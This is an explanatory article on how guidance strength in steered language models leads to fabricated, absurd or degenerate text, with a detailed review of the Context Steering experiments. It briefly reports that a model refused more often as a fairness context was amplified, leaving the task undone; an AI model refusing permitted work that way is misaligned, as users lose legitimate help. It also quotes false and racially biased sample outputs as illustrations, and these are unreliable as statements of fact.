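# Guidance strength and hallucination in steered language models

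## What does it mean to strengthen a context's hold on a language model?

Guidance is a technique that makes a language model follow part of its input, called the context, more closely than ordinary prompting does. The context may be a description of the user, a persona for the model to play, an instruction or a source document. For example, someone who asks a chatbot to explain Newton's second law may add "I am a toddler", and the answer will usually be simpler. Guidance measures how much that addition changes the model's predictions and then exaggerates the change. The amount of exaggeration is the guidance strength, written λ (lambda). The method needs no retraining, but at high strength it can cause problems ranging from invented facts to unreadable text.

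### How a model chooses its next word

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary of roughly ten thousand to a hundred thousand entries. At each step, the model gives every token in the vocabulary a raw score, or logit. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, so that the results are all positive and add up to one. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) compares choosing the next token to throwing a dart at a line. Each token occupies a stretch of the line as long as its probability, and the dart lands at random. The model adds the token it hits to the text and repeats the process.

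Most systems adjust the probabilities of possible next tokens before sampling one. A low temperature makes likely tokens more likely and unlikely ones less likely, while truncation removes the least likely tokens.

This procedure never checks a statement against the world. Training adjusts the model until it gives high probability to the text in its training data, and as Aboulalaâ points out, the training objective has no term for whether that text is true. A high probability means that a continuation is typical. Typical statements are often true, which is a large part of why language models are useful, but guidance works entirely on the scores, which don't separately measure truth.

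### Why ordinary prompting can feel too weak

A context normally acts through the same scores. If the user puts "I am a toddler" before the question, every later prediction shifts a little, by an amount that depends on the model's training and that the user cannot set. Often the shift is too small for the purpose. In *Trusting Your Evidence*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2023) gave LLaMA, an early open model from Meta, a document stating that Argentina won the football World Cup in 1978, 1986 and 2022. When asked how many World Cups Argentina had won, the model answered two rather than three. In *Steer Model beyond Assistant*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) describe a model that is told to play a six-year-old child but, when asked about the melting point of iron, answers 1,538 degrees Celsius.

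The two failures probably have different causes. Shi and colleagues attribute the Argentina answer partly to outdated knowledge from the model's training, which outweighed the text in the prompt. Dong and colleagues attribute the failure with the six-year-old to post-training, the later stage in which developers turn a raw text predictor into a helpful and articulate assistant. That style is hard to override when an application needs a different one. Sanchez, Fan and colleagues (2023) write in *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance* that long answers can also drift from the prompt as they grow, because standard generation treats the prompt and the model's earlier output as one string.

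The number of instructions also matters. In *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness*, Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) took the system prompt of an adventure game (a system prompt is the set of standing instructions that a developer places before a conversation) and added between one and twenty simple if-then rules. Models from early 2025, including some reasoning models, followed a few rules reasonably well, but their pass rate fell towards zero as the number grew, even though no instructions conflicted and no user tried to trick the model. The real system prompts that Mu and colleagues collected contained about five such rules on average. Later models may well do better on this test, but a broader complaint from Dong and colleagues would still apply. They argue that prompting lets people describe the behaviour they want but gives them no control over how strongly the model follows that description.

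### Amplifying the difference a context makes

Guidance supplies that control by running the model twice for every token. One pass takes in the context, the request and the answer so far. The other, the baseline pass, takes in the request and the answer so far but leaves the context out. Subtracting the baseline logits from the logits of the first pass gives, token by token, the difference that the context makes. He, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *Context Steering*, call this difference the contextual influence. The method then adds λ times the difference to the scores from the pass with the context, which comes to:

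guided logit = (1 + λ) · logit(with context) − λ · logit(without context)

Softmax and sampling proceed as usual, and the chosen token joins the text in both passes before the next step.

At λ = −1 the model answers as if the context were absent. At λ = 0 the second term vanishes, leaving ordinary prompting. Values between the two weaken the context's effect, and values above 0 strengthen it. Values below −1 push the model away from answers the context would make more likely.

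A toy example with invented numbers shows the arithmetic. Suppose the context is "I am a toddler", the answer so far reads "Newton's second law", and the vocabulary has only three words. The last four columns give each word's rounded probability at different strengths.

| Next word | Logit without context | Logit with context | Difference | λ = −1 | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
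| "states" | 3 | 2 | −1 | 71% | 38% | 9% | under 1% |
| "means" | 2 | 2 | 0 | 26% | 38% | 24% | 2% |
| "like" | 0 | 1.5 | +1.5 | 4% | 23% | 67% | 98% |

Under ordinary prompting, "like" is still the least probable of the three words. At λ = 1 it is the most probable, and at λ = 3 it has almost all the probability. Changing the temperature could not produce this reordering, because temperature scales all the gaps between scores by the same factor. The probability of "means" falls sharply even though its score stays at 2 throughout, because a competing word's score rises.

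Shi and colleagues write the same rule in terms of probabilities. It divides a token's probability with the context by its probability without the context, raises this ratio to the power λ, and multiplies the result by the token's probability with the context. It then rescales the results for all tokens to add up to one. If the context makes a token five times as probable, λ = 1 multiplies its weight by 5 and λ = 3 multiplies it by 125. Small increases in λ can therefore have large effects, and they favor whatever the context makes more likely, whether or not it is true.

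The method needs access to the model's scores, which an ordinary chat window does not provide, and it roughly doubles the computation. It also does not specify what the baseline pass should contain. He and colleagues omit the context. Dong and colleagues replace the persona with a default system prompt such as "You are a helpful assistant", so the difference between their two passes reflects how the persona differs from the standard assistant, and λ = −1 would bring back that assistant rather than a model with no instructions. Others use a negative prompt, which describes the behaviour they want to avoid. The baseline determines what counts as the context's effect, and the formula amplifies all of that effect, including parts the user did not have in mind.

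### From image generators to text

The formula comes from image generation. Diffusion models produce a picture by starting from random noise and removing it step by step, often to match a label such as a dog breed. In 2021 Dhariwal and Nichol introduced classifier guidance, which used a separate image classifier to push each step towards pictures it would assign to the label. The classifier had to be trained on noisy images. The method also raised the suspicion that the generator was partly just fooling classifiers, since the usual measures of image quality rely on classifiers too.

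Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, removed the classifier. They trained a single network on labeled pictures but blanked out the label at random for some of them, so the network learned to predict with and without a label. At generation time they combined the two predictions with weights of 1 + w and −w, which is the formula above with w in place of λ. This still uses a classifier implicitly. By Bayes' rule, the ratio of a picture's probability with the label to its probability without it is proportional to the probability of the label given the picture, so the ratio measures how strongly the picture indicates its label. Ho and Salimans note that this correspondence is only approximate with real networks. Raising w improves the quality of individual pictures but makes them less varied. The technique has become standard in most diffusion models for images and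 video, according to *Diffusion Models without Classifier-free Guidance* (2025).

Researchers had already tried related contrasts on text. Shi and colleagues list as forerunners a 2015 method for making dialogue replies more varied, a 2021 method that contrasts the full input with a shortened version of it, and contrastive decoding, introduced in 2022, which contrasts a large model with a small one. In 2023, Sanchez and colleagues applied the image formula itself to language models to keep generated text on topic. They observed that language models often don't need the special training that image models do, because a language model can already continue a text whose opening is missing. In one of their examples, the model is instructed to respond enthusiastically to a question about the Cambridge Analytica scandal. Ordinary sampling gives a flat summary, while the guided answer opens with "Oh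 my goodness!"

Other researchers applied guidance to different kinds of context. Shi and colleagues, also in 2023, used a source document as the context to make answers and summaries keep to the document, and called their version context-aware decoding. He and colleagues used facts about the user, such as age or taste in films, to personalise answers. Mu and colleagues tried using guidance to enforce the rules in a system prompt, and Dong and colleagues used it to hold a model to a persona, calling the method system prompt strength. Even so, *Guidance Contrastive Token Credit Assignment for Discrete Policy Optimization* (2026) describes guidance as not widely adopted for running large language models.

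Each group picked its own symbol, and the same number can mean different strengths in different papers.

| Work | Context | Symbol for strength | Value for ordinary prompting | Conversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and Salimans | image label | w | 0 | λ = w |
| Sanchez and colleagues | prompt | γ | 1 | λ = γ − 1 |
| Shi and colleagues | source document or instruction | α | 0 | λ = α |
| He and colleagues | facts about the user | λ | 0 | none needed |
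| Mu and colleagues | system prompt | γ | 1 | λ = γ − 1 |
| Dong and colleagues | persona or other system prompt | α | 0 | λ = α |

So the γ = 1.5 that Sanchez and colleagues use on standard benchmarks is λ = 0.5, and the γ = 5 behind the Cambridge Analytica answer is λ = 4. In the work of Mu and colleagues, α sets a plausibility cut-off, which bars tokens to which the ordinarily prompted model gives too low a probability, and does not measure strength. He and colleagues print a probability version of their formula that starts from the distribution without context and raises the ratio to the power λ, whereas their main formula implies 1 + λ. When they combine two contexts, they also measure strength from the answer without context, so ordinary prompting with a single context has a strength of 1 on that scale. Activation steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its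 internal states while it generates, has its own strength scale, which cannot be converted to λ.

### Fabrication, absurd content and degenerate text

Fabrication is a fluent statement presented as fact that is false or has no basis. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) give the example of an answer naming Haruki Murakami as the winner of the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, which Jon Fosse won. Absurd content is readable but forces the context into a subject where it does not belong. When He and colleagues combined "I enjoy comedy movies" with a question about the sombre science-fiction film *Blade Runner 2049*, strong guidance produced a passage on "Replicant humor". Degenerate text is no longer readable language and consists of fused words, loops or random strings. For example, the same method produced "mechanical engineeringndeals with systems and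 structures" at λ = 6.

These categories can overlap. The *Blade Runner* answer, which credits a grim film with comic relief, is absurd and perhaps also false, yet He and colleagues present it as a success in personalisation. Readers can recognise degenerate output from the text alone, but a fabrication can read exactly like a correct answer, so finding it requires comparing the answer with something else.

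Faithfulness is agreement with a supplied text, whether or not the text is true, and factuality is agreement with the world. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a document which claims that the 2024 Olympics took place on Mars. If a model is asked where the Games took place according to the document and answers "Paris", the answer is true but unfaithful, while "Mars" would be faithful but false. Following instructions in the context is a third property. A model told to answer as a six-year-old may give the melting point of iron correctly to four digits, but it has not answered as a six-year-old would.

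Most of these failures are usually called hallucination, which obscures the differences between them. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) divides hallucination into factuality hallucination and faithfulness hallucination. Bang and colleagues would reserve the word for output that conflicts with the model's input or its training data. By their definition, a model whose training ended in 2023 is out of date, but not hallucinating, if it names Tokyo as the latest host of the Summer Olympics. Liu and colleagues argue that every use of the word assumes some reference for what is true and some rule for settling conflicts between sources, and that a claim to have cut hallucinations by 40% is hard to interpret without knowing both.

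The difference between faithfulness to a source and factual accuracy matters for guidance. Shi and colleagues promise fewer hallucinations in their subtitle and report gains in "factuality" for news summaries, but the factuality scores compare each summary with its source article, so they measure faithfulness. If the article is wrong, a better score can mean that the summary repeats the mistake more exactly.

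## Why can stronger guidance favour false or absurd text?

Guidance scores each possible next token by how probable it is given the context and by how much the context raises that probability. Increasing λ gives more weight to the second factor. A token that the context makes thirty times as likely can therefore overtake one that is probable with or without the context, even if the more probable token is the true one.

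### What the formula selects

The probability form of the guidance rule follows from the logits. Within one pass, a logit equals the logarithm of the token's probability plus a constant that is the same for every token. The guided logit is therefore the logarithm of the probability with the context, plus λ times the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, plus a constant. Softmax takes exponentials, which turn the sum into a product, and the constants cancel:

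guided probability ∝ p(token with context) × [p(token with context) / p(token without context)]^λ

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the right-hand side is a token's weight before rescaling. The derivation is algebra and holds for any language model.

As with image labels, Bayes' rule shows that the ratio equals the probability of the context after the new token appears divided by the context's probability before, so it measures how strongly the token signals the context. Sanchez and colleagues start from a distribution that multiplies a text's ordinary probability by a power of the probability of the prompt given the text. *VPG* (2026), which covers image and video generators that work token by token, applies the same rule at each step.

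According to *Perception-Alignment Tradeoff in CFG Based Sampling* (2026), the Bayesian reading of the ratio as a proper probability of the context holds only if the two predictions are consistent with Bayes' rule. For a language model, the prediction without context would have to be the average of its predictions under all possible contexts, weighted by how common each context is. Guidance does not ensure this. Without this condition, the ratio still shows how strongly a token points to one pass rather than the other as its source. This weaker reading also applies when the baseline pass contains a default system prompt.

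Neither reading includes a term for truth. Any tendency towards true statements that the model learned in training stays in the first factor, while a larger λ raises the exponent on the second. The effect therefore depends on the context. If the context is a document about Argentina's three World Cups, the ratio is higher for "three", which is correct. When the context is a user's taste in films, the ratio is higher for words about that taste, whatever the film is like. The derivation shows that guidance adds weight without regard to truth, not that it favours falsehood.

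### A worked example

Suppose a user writes "I enjoy comedy" and asks about a serious science-fiction film. The answer so far reads "The film is a work of", and only three continuations are possible. The probabilities in this example are invented.

| Continuation | Without context | With context (λ = 0) | Ratio | λ = 1 | λ = 2 | λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| science fiction | 90% | 80% | 0.89 | 37% | 2% | under 0.1% |
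| thriller | 9.9% | 17% | 1.72 | 15% | 2% | 0.1% |
| comedy | 0.1% | 3% | 30 | 47% | 96% | 99.8% |

At λ = 1, the weights are:

- science fiction: 0.80 × 0.889 = 0.711
- thriller: 0.17 × 1.717 = 0.292
- comedy: 0.03 × 30 = 0.900

The weights add up to 1.903, so comedy's share is 0.900 / 1.903, or about 47%. At λ = 2, the ratios are squared, so the weights become 0.632, 0.501 and 27, and comedy's share rises to 27 / 28.13, or about 96%.

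With ordinary prompting, the model would call the film a comedy only 3% of the time. The context "I enjoy comedy" added less than three percentage points to that probability but multiplied it by 30, and guidance acts on the relative change. If one request in a hundred about this film included that context, an answer containing the word "comedy" would raise the probability that the context was present from 1% to 30%. The word is a good clue to the user's taste, even though it describes the film poorly.

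The ratio for "science fiction" also could never be higher than about 1.11, because its probability without context is already 90% and no probability can exceed 100%. Obvious answers therefore have little room to gain. *Explaining and Improving Contrastive Decoding* (Chang, Peng and colleagues, 2024) describes the same problem when the contrast is between a large and a small model, and calls it "obvious blindness". In the paper's example, both models favour "bees", the clearest answer to a simple question, but only the large one also gives some probability to "invertebrates". The contrast then makes "invertebrates" the top answer, although many invertebrates cannot fly and so don't fit the question's clues.

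Chang and colleagues explain this as extrapolation. The contrast extends the change from the small model to the large one in a straight line, to a hypothetical model that is even larger. This works only where the straight line is a good forecast. Guidance can be seen the same way. λ = 0 gives a prediction the model actually makes, while any higher value extends the line from the prediction without context, through the one with context, to a point that neither pass produces.

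As λ grows, all the probability moves to the token with the highest ratio, however unlikely that token was, as long as its probability was not zero. In the example, the odds of comedy against science fiction are 0.0375 at λ = 0, and each increase of 1 in λ multiplies them by 33.75. *What Exactly Does Guidance Do in Masked Discrete Diffusion Models* (He, Rojas and Tao, 2025) proves a matching result for generators that start from blanked-out tokens and fill them in. With one token to fill and no estimation errors, strong guidance moves all the probability to content found only in the requested class, leaving none for content shared with other classes. Plain facts about a film belong in answers to every kind of user, so by this logic they disappear first.

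Zhou, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Classifier-Free Guidance for Auto-Regressive Image Generation*, tested this limit on three image generators that produce pictures token by token, always choosing the highest-scoring token. Scores from the pass with the prompt gave almost plain blocks of colour, because repeating the previous token nearly always scored highest. Scores from only the difference between the passes with and without the prompt, which correspond to an unlimited λ, gave pictures with overly complex textures. A standard finite strength gave usable pictures, so some amplification corrected a fault in these models. Text generators usually work without amplification, as Zhou and colleagues note, so the useful amount may be different for them.

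A word that signals the context can also appear in a true sentence. Among the answers about *Blade Runner 2049* that He and colleagues print for a comedy fan, several at intermediate strengths state that the film is not a comedy. Guidance brought up comedy there without making the claim false. This cannot happen in the invented example, because the sentence is already worded so that a genre must come next. Only experiments can show how often amplified words end up in false claims.

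### Unlikely tokens and unreliable ratios

The comedy example has three candidates, while a real model has tens of thousands. Most have tiny probabilities in both passes, but for some the ratio between the two probabilities is large.

Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) found this problem in *Contrastive Decoding*, which scores tokens by comparing the probabilities from a large model and a small one. In a passage where "1961" was a correct continuation, the large model gave the meaningless token "NetMessage" a probability of 3 in a billion, and the small model gave it 8 in a hundred trillion. Both probabilities were negligible, but their ratio of about 37,500 was far higher than the ratio for "1961". Correct tokens could also score too low. The models split "unicorn" into "unic" and "orn". After "unic", both gave "orn" a probability close to 99%, so its ratio was almost exactly 1 and it scored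 lower than bad continuations. Li and colleagues addressed both problems by adding a plausibility cut-off.

Li and colleagues scored tokens by the ratio alone. Guidance also keeps the ordinary probability as a factor, which protects "orn" at low strength, but this protection weakens quickly as λ rises. Suppose a hypothetical stray token has a probability of one in a million and a ratio of 50, and competes with a fragment that has a 99% probability and a ratio of 1. The stray token's share is negligible at λ = 1, about 11% at λ = 3 and about 86% at λ = 4. If the model picks it, it breaks a half-written word. With the figures for "NetMessage", the stray token would overtake the fragment by λ = 2.

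*Context Steering* reports fused words and random strings at extreme strengths and describes them as numerical issues. The arithmetic above could explain them without any rounding error, because it shows that a token unlikely in both passes can win. It is a conjecture that such tokens caused these particular outputs, and the two sets of probabilities at each broken word could confirm or refute it.

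The ratios may also be wrong. A model sees few examples of rare continuations in training, so it has little basis for telling a one-in-a-million continuation from a one-in-ten-million one. *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling* (2022) tested models trained on artificial languages whose true probabilities were known. The models underestimated the probability of rare well-formed sequences and overestimated that of rare ill-formed ones. This evidence is indirect, because the experiments used older models and measured the probabilities of whole sequences.

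Increasing λ amplifies the real effect of the context, along with any error that differs between the passes with and without it. If both passes overrate a token by the same factor, the errors cancel in the ratio. An error of 1 in the difference between the logits multiplies a token's weight by about 2.7 at λ = 1 and by about 55 at λ = 4. A large vocabulary makes this worse, because the highest of many thousands of estimated ratios is likely to be an overestimate. None of these works measures how large such errors are when one model runs with and without a context, so how much they contribute to false or absurd text is unknown.

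Chidambaram, Gatmiry and colleagues (2024) prove a similar effect in diffusion models. In *What does guidance do?*, they show that for any nonzero estimation error, there are cases where strong enough guidance almost always produces a sample unlike anything in the data. Strong guidance first pushes the sample into regions where data are scarce. With perfect estimates the sample would come back, but small errors in those regions can prevent its return, even with infinite numerical precision. This result supports the account of unreliable ratios only by analogy, because language models have no equivalent of the gradual noise removal on which the proof depends. Zhou and colleagues warn that explanations built on that process do not carry over directly to token-by-token models.

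### How one error leads to another

Each chosen token becomes part of the input to both passes. If guidance leads the model to write that the film is a comedy, a description of the jokes becomes a natural next sentence, and ordinary prediction can produce it without further guidance.

An answer is also more likely to contain an error when it has more places where one could occur. Suppose an answer has ten independent places where it could wrongly call the film funny. With a 3% chance at each, about a quarter of answers would contain at least one such error. At 47%, the level that λ = 1 produced in the example, nearly all would.

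*Progress by Pieces* (Park, Jang and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem in images generated row by row. If the prompt asks for four bags and the model has already drawn five handles in the upper part, nothing it draws below can fix the count. In text, a later sentence can withdraw an earlier one, but guidance gives the correction no extra weight unless it also signals the context.

But guidance can also weaken as the answer grows. The baseline pass lacks the context but includes the answer so far. When that answer is already about comedy, the baseline pass also gives further comedy a high probability, so the ratio shrinks. If the two passes are consistent with Bayes' rule, no token's ratio can exceed 1 divided by the probability of the context given the answer so far. Once the answer makes the context 50% probable, the ratio can't exceed 2. At 90%, the limit is about 1.11, and even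 λ = 6 could multiply a token's weight by at most 1.9. Under this assumption, guidance acts most strongly near the start of an answer and then fades, and ordinary prediction elaborates on whatever guidance started.

*Context Steering* prints three broken outputs for high positive strengths, and some of them look like this. Two are garbled mainly at the beginning and then become largely readable. The third starts well but ends in what looks like scraps of web pages, which a consistent pair of passes should not produce so late. The third example suggests that real ratios break the Bayesian limit, though three selected examples cannot establish this.

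One possible reason is that the guided text becomes strange. Mu and colleagues remark that guidance seems to violate a basic principle of deep learning, that models work best in conditions similar to their training. An odd word gives both passes a context less like the training data, so their estimates may be worse and the next ratio less reliable. Repeated at each step, this would turn slightly odd text into unreadable text. This is a plausible conjecture, but moderate guidance succeeded in some of Mu and colleagues' tests, so the decline does not always start.

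### From single tokens to whole texts

The formula extends only approximately from tokens to complete answers. Several papers use this extension to describe guidance as selecting texts in proportion to how strongly they signal the context.

The formula for whole texts in *Context Steering* uses the exponent λ, but the paper's token rule implies 1 + λ. In the comedy example at λ = 2, an exponent of λ would give comedy 47%, while the token rule gives 96%.

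The other difficulty remains after correcting the exponent. At every token, guidance divides the weights by their total so that they add up to one, and that total depends on the text so far. In the comedy example it was 1.90 at λ = 1 and 28.1 at λ = 2, but it is exactly 1 where the context makes no difference. Reweighting whole texts would instead divide every text's weight by the same total. Sanchez and colleagues and Park and colleagues both write the two methods as equivalent, leaving out the varying totals. *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves that they differ in the related case of temperature, which raises probabilities to a power without any contrast. The same algebra applies to guidance. *Cola2* (2026) derives the reweighting for single tokens and correctly states that this guarantees nothing about the distribution of complete outputs.

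Suppose half of all answers to comedy fans open with a joke, and the other half open plainly and mention comedy later. Answers to everyone else open plainly and never mention comedy. The two groups of users are the same size, and the baseline pass reflects the mixture of their answers. Both kinds of answer to comedy fans identify the user equally well by the end, so reweighting whole texts would leave each at 50%. Token-by-token guidance compares only the openings. A joke has a probability of 50% with the context and 25% without it, while a plain opening has 50% and 75%. Guidance therefore opens with a joke 75% of the time at λ = 1 and about 96% of the time at λ = 3. It favours answers that reveal the context early, even though the others reveal it just as clearly by the end.

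Work on related methods describes this as short-sightedness. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) explains that low-temperature sampling averages over a token's possible continuations before sharpening, whereas reweighting whole texts sharpens each complete continuation before averaging. *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (2025) similarly notes that enforcing constraints one token at a time can lead a model to a partial text that has no good continuation. He, Rojas and Tao find that their exact result for one token already fails for two.

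Chidambaram and colleagues prove that step-by-step guidance can also make diffusion models produce exaggerated samples. They consider two classes of data that do not overlap, so every example can be classified with certainty. Reweighting complete examples from the requested class would therefore change nothing at any positive strength. Step-by-step guidance still pushes samples to the edge of the class farthest from the other one, towards what they call "archetypes". The joking openings show that generating text token by token can produce a similar bias. This may explain the caricatured personas that strongly guided language models sometimes produce, but that is still a conjecture.

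## What did the Context Steering experiments find as strength rose?

*Context Steering*, by He and colleagues, first appeared in May 2024, and a revised version followed at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2025. Most of the experiments used Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small chat model that Meta released in 2023, usually with a sentence about the user as the context. As λ rose, the answers fitted the user more closely, but some also made false claims. How often that happened is unknown, because the study's only test of factual accuracy used multiple-choice questions.

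### Comedy in *Blade Runner 2049*

In the film experiment, He and colleagues paired a user's taste with a film of a different kind. In one pair, "I enjoy comedy movies" preceded a question about *Blade Runner 2049*. At λ = −1, where the model ignores the context, the answer plainly describes the film. It correctly names the director and writers and places the story 30 years after the first film. At intermediate strengths, the answers begin by stating that the film is not a comedy. One says it may not suit a comedy fan. Another mentions moments of dark humour and satire, and says such a viewer might still enjoy parts of it.

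At λ = 3, the answer still calls the film science fiction but also lists comic elements. Under the heading "Replicant humor", it claims that the film's artificial humans have humorous exchanges, particularly about their creators. It describes Jared Leto's delivery as over-the-top, campy comic relief and credits Harrison Ford with dry wit and sarcasm.

The film supports some of this. Ford's character has a few dry lines. When the hero asks whether his dog is real, he tells him to ask the dog. Some viewers find Leto's performance overdone, so "campy" is a defensible opinion. "Comic relief" is much harder to defend, since Leto plays a tycoon who makes solemn speeches and kills a newly made replicant. The humorous exchanges about creators seem to have no basis in the film. Its replicants talk about their origins gravely. In the opening scene, one replicant tells another, "You've never seen a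 miracle," and the other kills him moments later. The claim about humorous exchanges is a specific fabrication that a reader who hasn't seen the film would have no reason to doubt.

He et al. count this answer as a success. They call it impressive that the method recognises that the film is not a comedy and still finds comic aspects in it. Their assessment assumes that the film has comic aspects.

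Other answers show that higher strength does not always mean more false content. At λ = 6.5, an answer about the same film contained broken phrases and a fragment of Russian, but it correctly stated that comedy is not a primary component. When the context was a taste for horror and the question was about *Mad Max: Fury Road*, the answer at λ = 3 opened with a stage direction about glancing nervously over the user's shoulder, then said that the film isn't strictly a horror film. The context mostly changed the tone, and the description of the film stayed roughly right.

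### What the raters scored

To test whether people noticed the personalisation, He and colleagues generated answers for 14 pairs of films and tastes at strengths of λ = −1, 0, 1, 2 and 3. Fifteen people rated these 70 texts from 1 (not personalised) to 5 (personalised) without knowing the strength. The Spearman rank correlation between λ and the ratings was 0.67, where 1 would mean that the ratings always rose with λ. The first version of the paper gives the same figure for eight participants.

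This is good evidence that λ controls something people can perceive, though the design probably helped. Participants saw the five answers to one request together, in random order, which makes differences between strengths easier to spot than when a user sees only one answer.

The ratings don't measure whether responses were true, because participants were instructed, "You don't have to consider whether responses are factually correct". A participant who followed this instruction could give the "Replicant humor" answer full marks while knowing it was wrong.

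Even the sample of good personalisation that participants saw first contains an apparent fabrication. In answer to a fan of psychological films who asks about Harry Potter, it claims that Professor Dumbledore tells Harry "the ones who mind don't matter, and the ones who matter don't mind". Dumbledore doesn't say this in the film. It is a popular saying, often attributed to Dr. Seuss or the financier Bernard Baruch. The paper doesn't give the strength used for this sample, so the sample can't count as evidence about high λ. But it shows how easily an invented detail can pass as a well-chosen one when people judge only whether an answer suits the user.

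Context Steering also reports ratings of the same texts by GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model. These scores did not clearly rise with λ, and about 79% of them were 3 or 4. The paper suggests that the model may have given middling scores regardless of the text, which is plausible for a judge of that generation. Only the human ratings therefore support the correlation.

### Physics for toddlers, and for two other users

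Newton's second law relates the force on an object to its mass and acceleration, so errors in explaining it are easier to identify than errors about a film's mood. With the context "I am a toddler", the answer at the modest strength of λ = 1 falsely claims that when you run really fast "you get bigger and bigger". But the ordinary answer, at λ = 0, is also wrong. It says that when something moves, something else is pushing it, whereas a moving object keeps going unless a force stops it. The model was already making mistakes when it simplified, and we can't tell from one sample at each strength whether amplification made them more frequent.

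Errors also appeared when λ was negative. With the context "I got a D- in elementary school science", λ = −3 pushes the model away from what that context would encourage. The answer calls Newton's second law "the law of torque" and explains it in terms of rotation. He et al. describe this as a more scholarly answer that refers to a more general form of the law. But the rotational version applies the second law to turning bodies, and "law of torque" is not a usual name for that law. The answer changed in the intended direction, which again drew attention away from a factual problem.

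The most troubling pair of answers comes from the contexts "I am a white person interested in science" and "I am a black person interested in science". At λ = −1 and below, the two explanations are much alike. At λ = 3, the white user gets a lecture about racial labels followed by a correct example, in which a force of 10 newtons accelerates a one-kilogram toy car. The black user gets a story in which a police officer chases them, and has to calculate the force the officer needs to stop them.

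Nothing in the context mentioned the police. The model associated the user's race with the scene, and amplifying the context brought that association into a physics lesson. The lesson also gets the physics wrong, equating the officer's acceleration of 5 metres per second squared with 18 kilometres an hour, which is a speed. He et al. flag the answer as potentially harmful and use it to show how the method can expose a model's biases. Anyone who amplifies a description of a user risks producing similar answers.

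### Questions with fixed answers

He and colleagues tested factuality on OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about elementary science, by adding irrelevant, false or long contexts and then amplifying them. Accuracy fell by at most 4.6% at λ = 3, or about one extra wrong answer in 22 questions. This is reassuring for this kind of task, because the model could still pick out most of the answers it would otherwise have known.

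The OpenBookQA result is much weaker evidence about open-ended answers. In a multiple-choice test, the model only has to prefer the right option to a few others, and it has no opportunity to invent a scene or a quotation. An irrelevant context may also change the probabilities of all the options by similar factors, in which case amplifying it would mostly preserve their order. But when the model answers a comedy fan's question about a film, it can choose at every step among many words that signal comedy. A model could therefore keep nearly all its accuracy on OpenBookQA and still produce "Replicant humor".

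The Bias Benchmark for QA describes short scenes that invite stereotypes. One scene involves a grandson and his grandfather, and the question asks which of them was not comfortable using the phone. The scene doesn't provide the answer, so the correct choice is "Unknown". He et al. amplified the context "All people should be treated equally regardless of age", with matching statements for other topics. On two models, T0pp and Mistral-7B-Instruct, accuracy rose with λ in every topic, and bias fell in most of them.

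The benchmark also has versions in which the text does give the answer, for instance by adding that the grandson was struggling with the app. On these, amplifying the instruction lowered accuracy across topics, making the models less faithful to the text they were given. He and colleagues suggest that the statement about equality obscured the added information, and leave the matter to later work. The guidance rule may explain the drop more simply. If a reminder about equality makes "Unknown" more probable, amplifying it favours that option whether or not the passage contains the answer. Part of the improvement on the ambiguous questions may then come from a growing preference for "Unknown" rather than from better reading.

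Refusals followed a similar pattern. He and colleagues tested implicit associations by asking Llama-2-7B-Chat to link words with groups of people, and collected 40 responses to each prompt. The model generally refused more often as they strengthened a context such as "All genders are equal". A refusal avoids the stereotype but leaves the task undone, which may not suit a developer who wants fair answers.

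### Where readable text ends

He and colleagues also scored four kinds of writing at λ = 0, 0.2, 0.5 and 1 for coherence (roughly, how well the text's parts fit together) and diversity (how little it repeats itself). The scores at the lowest and highest strengths were as follows:

| Kind of text | Coherence, λ = 0 | Coherence, λ = 1 | Diversity, λ = 0 | Diversity, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia | 0.680 | 0.684 | 0.782 | 0.758 |
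| Science fiction | 0.614 | 0.595 | 0.879 | 0.907 |
| News | 0.698 | 0.669 | 0.807 | 0.806 |
| Poem | 0.627 | 0.608 | 0.858 | 0.891 |

Context Steering concludes that its method does not affect coherence or diversity. The changes are small, but coherence is lower at λ = 1 for three of the four kinds of text, and for science fiction and news it falls with each increase in λ. Coherence and diversity were scored only up to λ = 1, while the film study went up to λ = 3, where the most striking false claims appeared. Neither score would detect a fabrication, since a fluent false claim can be both coherent and varied.

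Context Steering provides only selected samples for stronger guidance. In the series with the toddler's physics lesson, the text breaks down gradually. The lesson is very silly but still readable at λ = 4. At λ = 5, one unreadable string appears between normal sentences. By λ = 7, the answer contains made-up words and a random code, "25c425c4", but still includes the point that pushing makes you go fast.

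Large negative values cause similar damage. At λ = −4 the model drops a letter and writes "Newton's econd law", and by −6 it runs whole phrases together. In another example, about meditation, the model at λ = −5 gives a mostly sensible list of health benefits surrounded by long fused words.

In the first version of the paper, He and colleagues recommended keeping λ between −3 and 3. In the later version, they widened the range to between −4 and 4 and added that the right limits depend on the case. Both ranges include λ = 3, where the white user's physics lesson begins with "I appreciate your genuine curiosity white person interested Science", which is already close to degenerate. The fabrication about *Blade Runner 2049* also comes from λ = 3, so limits chosen for readability do not protect against false content.

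### Inferring the context from a finished text

The method also works in reverse. Given a finished text, He and colleagues looked for the context, or the value of λ, that would make the model most likely to write it. They applied this to hateful tweets that imply a message without stating it. For tweets about black people, with two possible messages, the method chose the right one 82% of the time. A language model that classified the tweets directly was right 50% of the time, the same as guessing, and people were right 88% of the time. For tweets about immigrants, with three possible messages, the method's advantage over direct classification was smaller, at 47% to 37%. For tweets about Muslims, the method had no advantage, scoring 60.5% to direct classification's 62%.

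So the difference between the two passes carries information about what a text implies, but it is also sensitive to style. When He and colleagues tried to use it to infer from physics explanations how much science the user knew, the explanations written for a toddler were rated less suited to a beginner than the others. They attribute this to a style so unlike ordinary explanations that the comparison was no longer meaningful. Amplifying the same difference can bring out that style as easily as it can produce a useful simplification.

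### Noisy histories and newer models

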